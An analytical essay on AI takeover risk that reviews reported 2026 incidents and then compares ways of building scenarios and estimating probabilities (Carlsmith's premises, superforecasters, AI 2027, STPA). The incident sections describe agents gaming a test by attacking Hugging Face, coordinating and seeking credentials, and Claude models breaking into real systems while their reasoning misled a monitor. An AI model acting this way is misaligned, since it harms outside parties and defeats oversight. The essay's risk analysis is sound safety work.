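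OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the exercises, but they pursued a passing score instead, which is the kind of unintended goal that theorists had described. They wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and some questioned whether attacking it was ethical. METR found that such doubts very rarely changed the agents' behaviour, although one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part.

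Even a short-term goal, such as a good score on today's test, can give an agent a reason to seek power if the task is hard enough. When the Hugging Face agents could not get the score through honest work, outside access and control over the records of their own actions became useful to them. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment, and 66 showed an interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login details.

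The agents differed from textbook power-seekers in some respects. Some agreed to risky experiments that would probably ruin their own chances or end their runs, because the results would help the others. An agent that valued its own continued operation above all else would not have agreed. METR also found that agents mostly shared discoveries, even when they gained nothing from it.

The incident also gives evidence on whether many copies of a model can work together. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and the group developed its own rules for avoiding duplicated work and protecting shared equipment. METR thinks they reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But they also shared a serious mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had a universal cheat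 within four hours. They kept going for days because they believed a further check would catch them, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set one up. Sienicki and Sienicki were right to warn that copies may make the same mistakes, but these copies coordinated much better than their warning suggested.

People noticed the problem early, but their first attempt to fix it failed. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests and wiped the board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were communicating again. The attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July. Early the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs, though METR could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest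 on 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Instances of that model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR did not catch the model lying but can't rule out that it did. The investigation did not cover whether the attackers would have been willing to do something worse.

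### Four break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, Anthropic had told the model to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

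In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abandon its task.

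In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after researchers replayed the Mythos 5 episode with increasingly strong hints that the internet was real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had reasoned its way to the convenient belief that it was in a simulation.

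Confusion about simulations also can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

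The goal in the four cases was closer to what the developers intended than the goal in the OpenAI incident. Every model was trying to complete its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide anything. But the models risked more harm to finish than the developers had intended.

Detection was the weakest point. Anthropic found the incidents only by searching old records, and it didn't find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A newer monitor, built to block escapes as they happen, caught the behaviour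 reliably.

Anthropic had also passed up a chance to make Mythos 5 safer. It trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and another without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. This is a small example of the pressure Carlsmith describes to deploy flawed systems because they are useful, although the tests available at the time showed only a slight difference between the two versions.

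### Which links held

| Link | Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Planning toward goals | Present, over several days | Present, over 10 to 34 hours of work |
| Unintended goal | Present: a passing score by any means | Partly: the assigned task, pursued past its limits |
| A reason to seek power | Present, but only for the sake of the test | Present, but only for the sake of the exercise |
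| Capability | Present | Present |
| Access | Present, and the agents extended it | Present through human error |
| Coordination between systems | Present | Absent |
| Failed detection and correction | Partly: the first fix failed and later ones worked | Detection came late, but no model resisted correction |
| Lasting power | Absent | Absent |
| Global scale | Absent | Absent |

On Apollo's scale, these events would probably be deviations, since neither METR nor Anthropic describes damage anywhere near $1.4 billion.

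The incidents confirm the early links, at least for one kind of situation. They show that models sometimes break serious rules outside the fictional scenarios researchers write for them. But the conditions were unusual. The companies had told the models to hack something and had switched off safeguards used in the public versions, and several of the tasks had no honest solution. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

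Training also seems to make a large difference. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of its eight standard models carried out the attack, but a variant that researchers had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38 per cent of runs. This supports the theory that rewarding small cheats can produce larger ones, but it also suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour. In a replica of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

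People contained every one of these incidents, which might also suggest that the later links are weak. McKerchar comes close to this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos. He describes the OpenAI break-in as more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. He is right about prevention. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

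Containment is much weaker evidence about what would happen with a system that was trying to keep power. As far as anyone has found, none of these agents was trying to do so. Much of the Hugging Face attack ended when hundreds of agents suddenly stopped running, which may have had nothing to do with anyone's defences. We also would have expected people to contain today's agents even if they could not contain far stronger ones. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people could contain such systems, and that containment of the 2026 incidents had a 99 per cent chance if so and a 90 per cent chance if not. Learning that it succeeded should raise their confidence from 50 to only about 52 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a small change.

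How the companies responded is more informative than the fact that they succeeded, and their record is mixed. OpenAI's first fix lasted about a day, and Anthropic took months to discover one of its incidents. But both companies did discover their incidents, and outsiders could examine the evidence.

Late detection also makes a lack of known incidents weaker evidence of safety than it appears. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions to be "very low but not negligible", and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Nobody knew at the time that an early version of the model had broken into outside systems two months earlier. METR's judgement may well have been correct, since the break-in happened during testing and not in public use.

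In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models the company had in mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If AI speeds up AI research, capability could improve faster than people learn to correct the faults these incidents revealed.

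### Why nobody can test the later links directly

A realistic test of whether AI systems could take lasting power from humanity would have to give them a real chance of doing it. Huang and colleagues point out that loss of control becomes fully observable only once containment has failed, when it may be too late to act. Uuk and colleagues describe the same problem as a limit on the evidence, since responsible researchers may never be able to run experiments with high external validity on the most dangerous properties. Weak evidence will therefore not necessarily mean that the danger is small.

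Simulations only partly solve this. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody can be sure whether they would have behaved better in the real world or wrongly concluded that it was also simulated. More capable models will probably be better at recognizing simulations.

The later links also depend on people. Whether a local incident becomes global depends on how governments, rival companies and the public react, and whether a loss of power is permanent depends on what they can still do decades later. A simulated computer network doesn't include these reactions or abilities. There is also only one human civilisation, so researchers cannot run repeated trials to measure how often it fails.

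People can test some parts of these scenarios. A company can time how long it takes to shut down every copy of a model, or plant misbehaviour in its own records and see whether the monitors find it. The operators of a power station can practise running it by hand. A failed drill exposes a real weakness, but people learn less from a successful one, because a drill does not adapt to their defences and a capable AI system might.

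## How scenarios are built and given probabilities

Estimating how likely a takeover is requires judgement, because nobody can measure the later links directly. The estimate depends partly on the form of the scenario, which can be a dated story, a list of premises, a pathway from hazard to harm, or an analysis of how people's control over a system could fail. The research agent that learned to chase test scores would look quite different in each form.

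| Form | The research agent in that form | What it helps people find |
|---|---|---|
| Dated narrative | In March, the company lets the agent approve its own changes. In June, the agent trains a successor that shares its goal. | How one event could lead to another |
| Chain of premises | The agent has a long-term goal. If so, it seeks power. If so, nobody stops it. | The claim on which people disagree |
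| Hazard pathway | Hazard: a wrong goal and wide permissions. Event: the agent passes its goal to later models. Harm: customers lose control of the systems they bought. | Places to put a safeguard |
| Systems-safety analysis | An engineer orders the agent to stop, but only after its changes have gone live. | Ways a safeguard could fail |

### A story with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known narrative with dated events, describes how a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from automating its programming to building superintelligence in a single year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the first ending they wrote, the race between developers continues and misaligned AI wipes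 out humanity. They later added a more hopeful ending, in which development slows down.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They think it is still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. Writing the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and other people can check concrete predictions later.

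The title of AI 2027 confused some readers. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence won't arrive that year.

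The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and the AI Futures Project put the pace of events at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's.

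The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

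So the story's timeline was too fast by one measure and too slow by another, and its authors' own model did not predict the change. They deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. But these checks mostly concern how quickly AI improves, and even a story with accurate dates could be wrong about whether superhuman AI would try to take over or whether people could stop it. The checks provide very little evidence on either question.

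### Multiplying premises

A chain of premises makes it easier to see where people disagree. Carlsmith's six premises run from the possibility of building AI that can plan and gain power to the claim that human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The 2021 estimate was

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 per cent by 2070. Carlsmith was inclined to add a percentage point or two for takeovers that did not fit all six premises, and in May 2022 raised the overall estimate to above 10 per cent.

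Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the 40 per cent for permanent disempowerment applies to a world in which misaligned AI has already done more than $1 trillion of damage. Damage of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of permanent disempowerment.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Treating the first two premises as certain, because companies today are plainly able and eager to build such systems, gives about 10 per cent with the other numbers unchanged.

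Carlsmith warned against taking the result too seriously. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Twelve reviewers of the argument gave overall estimates that varied even more, from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with half at or below 2 per cent. Two of the three highest estimates came from people who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

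The forecasting company Good Judgment then put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
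| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree on the chance of a very costly AI disaster. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives about 14 per cent for Carlsmith and 10 per cent for the superforecasters. They disagree mostly about whether such a disaster would lead to existential catastrophe. Multiplying the last two probabilities puts the chance of that, given a disaster, at 38 per cent for Carlsmith and 2 per cent for the superforecasters.

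Changing the probabilities of just two premises can greatly change the total. Using the superforecasters' figures for $1 trillion of damage and for permanent disempowerment would have lowered Carlsmith's total from 5 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. Doubling both of Carlsmith's 40 per cent figures would instead have raised it to about 21 per cent. The lowest of the twelve reviewers' estimates was so low almost entirely because of two figures, 0.1 per cent for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5 per cent for disempowerment. Replacing both with 40 per cent would have raised that total about 32,000-fold, to 0.7 per cent.

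Carlsmith lowered the estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters. Carlsmith found their written arguments not very persuasive, and their record is less established for questions about the distant future. The last premise is also largely a question of ethics, and a good forecasting record is not much of a guide to ethics. Using Carlsmith's 95 per cent for that premise would raise the product of the superforecasters' probabilities from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

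Some of the superforecasters' other answers look dated. They gave artificial general intelligence a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, while Lifland and colleagues now give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. The superforecasters also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6 per cent if general intelligence arrived by 2070, so their low total depended partly on the deadline.

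Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the steps in their four-step decision tree when they published it in 2025, so they offered illustrative sets of numbers. In one, AI that outperforms humans at every task has a 20 per cent chance of arriving, and each of the remaining three steps has a 10 per cent chance. This gives a 0.38 per cent risk of doom, matching a published figure from superforecasters. The total would be the same if such AI were certain to arrive and had a 2 per cent chance of taking over, with the other steps unchanged. A matching total therefore doesn't show how the forecasters reached theirs, and two people who both say 0.38 per cent might want completely different safeguards.

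Some research divides AI experts into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people can't control. If that is right, averaging their estimates would produce a number that hardly anyone believes.

### From hazard to harm

Chin's pathway models cover six risks without assigning probabilities. Each risk has a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart of the steps between them. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. In between, companies adopt AI widely, workers lose their livelihoods, and many people can no longer afford what they need.

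A flowchart like this helps people decide where to act. Customers want general capabilities from AI, so removing that hazard would be hard. Chin therefore suggests acting later in the sequence, by managing how AI spreads through society and making sure people's needs are met. For biological weapons, developers can help at the start of the sequence by limiting what biological design tools can do, and governments can help at the end by preparing for pandemics.

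Sudden loss of control gets much less of this treatment because, as Chin observes, people who worry about it concentrate on preventing superintelligence or aligning it. The safeguards in Chin's own model for this risk therefore come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. That may well be the best place to stop a superintelligence, but people won't look for later safeguards if nobody describes the later steps.

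Chin also compares each risk with a historical event, using the Chilean coup of 1973 for a sudden takeover. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 per cent in March, but the armed forces overthrew him in September, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. The coup shows that a government can quickly lose power to an organised group with different aims, and that the loss can be hard to reverse.

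The comparison for gradual loss of control is less convincing. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares. As Chin says, automated trading had spread for years before the market fell in minutes, so a gradual build-up can end abruptly. But the main indices rebounded within half an hour, and the hardest question about gradual loss of control is whether people could recover from it.

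Pathway models can also become too vague to be useful. In the model for geopolitical risk, the hazard is an unstable world and the consequence is war, but the event linking them "could be triggered by any event". That may be true, but it gives a government little idea of what to watch for.

### When safeguards work as designed

Accidents can happen even if no component breaks. For example, an alarm may work perfectly and still reach the operator too late. Engineers in safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems like this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method treats safety as a problem of control, so an accident means a system has gone outside its safe limits and nobody has brought it back.

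Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent working inside a generic AI company, in four steps:

1. They listed the losses to prevent, such as losing control of the company's own code, and the conditions that could lead to them. One such condition is an agent that works faster than its overseers can respond.
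2. They mapped who controls what. A safety team and a software engineer give the agent commands, and the agent changes the code.
3. They considered how each command could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it too early or too late, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
4. They worked out how each unsafe command could come about.

For example, a safety team might give the command to shut down an agent too late because it needed several people's approval or a warning was stuck in a queue. Even a timely command might fail if the agent had started other programs that kept running after it stopped. If the team had once shut down an agent that was doing nothing wrong, engineers might be slower to cooperate the next time.

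A language model helped generate about 250 such scenarios. These were too specific to work with, so a separate instance of the model grouped them into about 30 general types (the published table has 35). The resulting list of small failures is unusually thorough, but Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a language model can skew which scenarios people consider, and that other analysts would probably draw up different lists.

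They used two other methods to look for problems that STPA might miss. One starts with a generic company built from what real companies publish about their safety rules. In this generic company, a named executive team can approve the temporary use of a model before a full audit, but no named person is responsible for restricting its use later. Real companies may have such a person without mentioning it publicly.

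The other method is to examine how ordinary work can weaken safeguards. If an agent writes much of a company's code and tests, later agents will treat that work as the standard, and the tests may share the systematic biases they are meant to catch. The agent's explanation may also mislead reviewers who check only whether the code matches it, much as Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

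Carlucci and colleagues deliberately give no probabilities and don't rank the scenarios. They point out that there is no standard way to divide loss of control into measurable steps, no past catastrophes to count, and no mature tests of how models tend to behave. Their analysis also covers only events inside the company. It can explain how engineers might lose control of their code, but it would take a separate argument to explain how the rest of the world then lost power.

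The method for finding gradual wear is also limited because it assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, and a misaligned system might. Barrett and colleagues likewise leave alignment out of their version of STPA, and consider it an open question whether the approach would work for artificial general intelligence.

### What the EU asks of companies

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess and mitigate four named systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories must write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify and use them in risk modelling, which the Code defines as specifying the pathways by which a risk from a model might materialise. Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" to "threat modelling" because a threat suggests an attacker, and some AI risks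 don't have one.

So a company that follows the Code has to explain how a capability or a fault could lead to harm, as well as publish test scores. For loss of control, the Code lists risk factors and mechanisms, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, but the company still has to work out what they would lead to. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that neither the Code nor California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

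SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight. They must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

Some companies now define their own risk pathways. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview in April. Carlucci and colleagues drew on such documents to describe their generic company. The generic company had not evaluated some of the safeguards on its most autonomous agents against its own pathways, and a list of pathways is little use for judging safety until someone checks whether the safeguards would block them.

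### How much detail should a scenario have?

Adding details to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, even though vivid details can make it feel more believable. If a scenario contains 20 details, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 12 per cent chance of being right. *AI 2027* contains far more than 20 details, so it almost certainly won't happen exactly as written.

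Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that they describe "one of many possible futures", and many of their details are interchangeable. For example, they imagine OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind, but the ending might be the same if the gap were ten months. The important question is how many similar stories would end the same way.

A reader can test how much a scenario's outcome depends on its details by changing them one at a time. If humanity survives in nearly every altered version, the original describes a freak accident, but if it dies out in nearly all of them, the danger doesn't depend on the details. The test requires a detailed story, and it is more informative when sceptics choose the changes.

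Writing out a scenario in detail can also expose missing steps that a summary would hide. A summary can present "AI takes over the economy" as a single step, but anyone describing it in detail has to explain who repairs the power stations.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Suppose an event is certain to happen, but a cautious forecaster never gives any step towards it a probability above 90 per cent. If the forecaster divides the event into three steps, the estimate for the whole event will be at most 73 per cent. With twelve steps, it will be at most 28 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the number of steps.

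Long chains can also mislead people who forget to update on the earlier steps. Suppose one company in five is careless, and each of its two safeguards fails half the time, while careful companies' safeguards never fail. Each safeguard then fails in 10 per cent of cases overall. Both fail in 5 per cent of cases, not the 1 per cent we would get by multiplying 10 per cent by 10 per cent. Once one safeguard has failed, we know the company is careless, so the other has a 50 per cent chance of failing too.

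Forecasters call this group of problems the multiple-stage fallacy, and the estimates show some sign of it. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that all six premises were true, about five times the result of multiplying their separate answers. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since multiplying the median answers doesn't necessarily give the median of the individual forecasters' products. One of the twelve reviewers gave six probabilities that multiply to 44 per cent but an overall estimate of 65 per cent.

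Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by rewriting the argument with three premises, given probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got an overall probability of about 5 per cent. As Carlsmith admits, this is a weak check, because someone who already has an overall figure will tend to choose numbers that fit it.

A single direct estimate can also mislead, because it can hide necessary steps, and some events do depend on many conditions. Carlsmith points out that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. The remedy is to estimate the same risk in several ways and look into any large differences.

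Some critics start instead with what has to go right. Suppose that a good future requires people to solve alignment, adopt the solution everywhere, respond to warnings and keep the peace, and that each step has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it. All four would succeed only 24 per cent of the time, which makes catastrophe look like the default, at 76 per cent. This framing has the opposite weakness, because it can leave out ways of surviving. People might fail to solve alignment in general but still keep their systems too limited to take over. Both lists of steps are useful, but a forecaster who gets a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from one and 76 per cent from the other has probably left routes out of at least one list.

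### Predicting the winner without the moves

The dispute over detail changes when the opponent is much cleverer than we are. On one view, we can expect a superintelligence to beat us, as we would expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner, but it is a mistake to ask how, because only someone equally clever could know.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because one proposed method looks unlikely. But whether the more intelligent player wins depends on the game and the starting position. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't beat a careful child. A chess grandmaster who started without a queen or rooks could lose to a decent club player. To predict that a superintelligence would win, we need to know something about its position, such as how much computing power it has, who can cut off its electricity, and how long people have to respond. We can estimate these without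 knowing its plan.

A defender of the argument could answer that a cleverer player may find possibilities nobody else knew about. Even the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which were far from superintelligent, set up a message board their developers had not intended them to have. This justifies leaving some probability for routes nobody has described, but not treating success as certain, since people may have overlooked obstacles too.

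An intermediate scenario can be specific without predicting the steps that lead to it. For example, "AI systems control most large data centres and enough robots to keep them running" leaves out how they gained control, but people can still ask whether it is possible, what signs would come before it, and what humans could do afterwards.

### Adding up the routes

Several unlikely routes can together make one intermediate scenario fairly likely. Suppose AI could take over in any of three ways, with the invented probabilities below. Each takeover is counted only under the route that succeeds first, so that none is counted twice.

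| Route to takeover | Chance of takeover by this route | Chance of lasting catastrophe if so | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's system escapes and gains power | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Several companies' systems act together | 3% | 60% | 1.8% |
| Systems that already run much of government seize the rest | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Total | 10% | | 5.4% |

No single route to takeover has more than a 5 per cent chance, but together the routes add up to 10 per cent. Someone who multiplied the probabilities along the escape route alone would report a risk of 1.6 per cent instead of 10. Splitting a route into ten more detailed stories would make each story less likely without changing the total.

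The table can also be used to compare safeguards. Making escape impossible would reduce the risk from 5.4 to 3.8 per cent if the other routes stayed the same, which they might not. If half of the systems that would have escaped joined with other companies' systems instead, the risk would be 4.4 per cent. Halving the chance of lasting catastrophe after any takeover would reduce the risk further, to 2.7 per cent, and would also help with routes nobody had thought to list.
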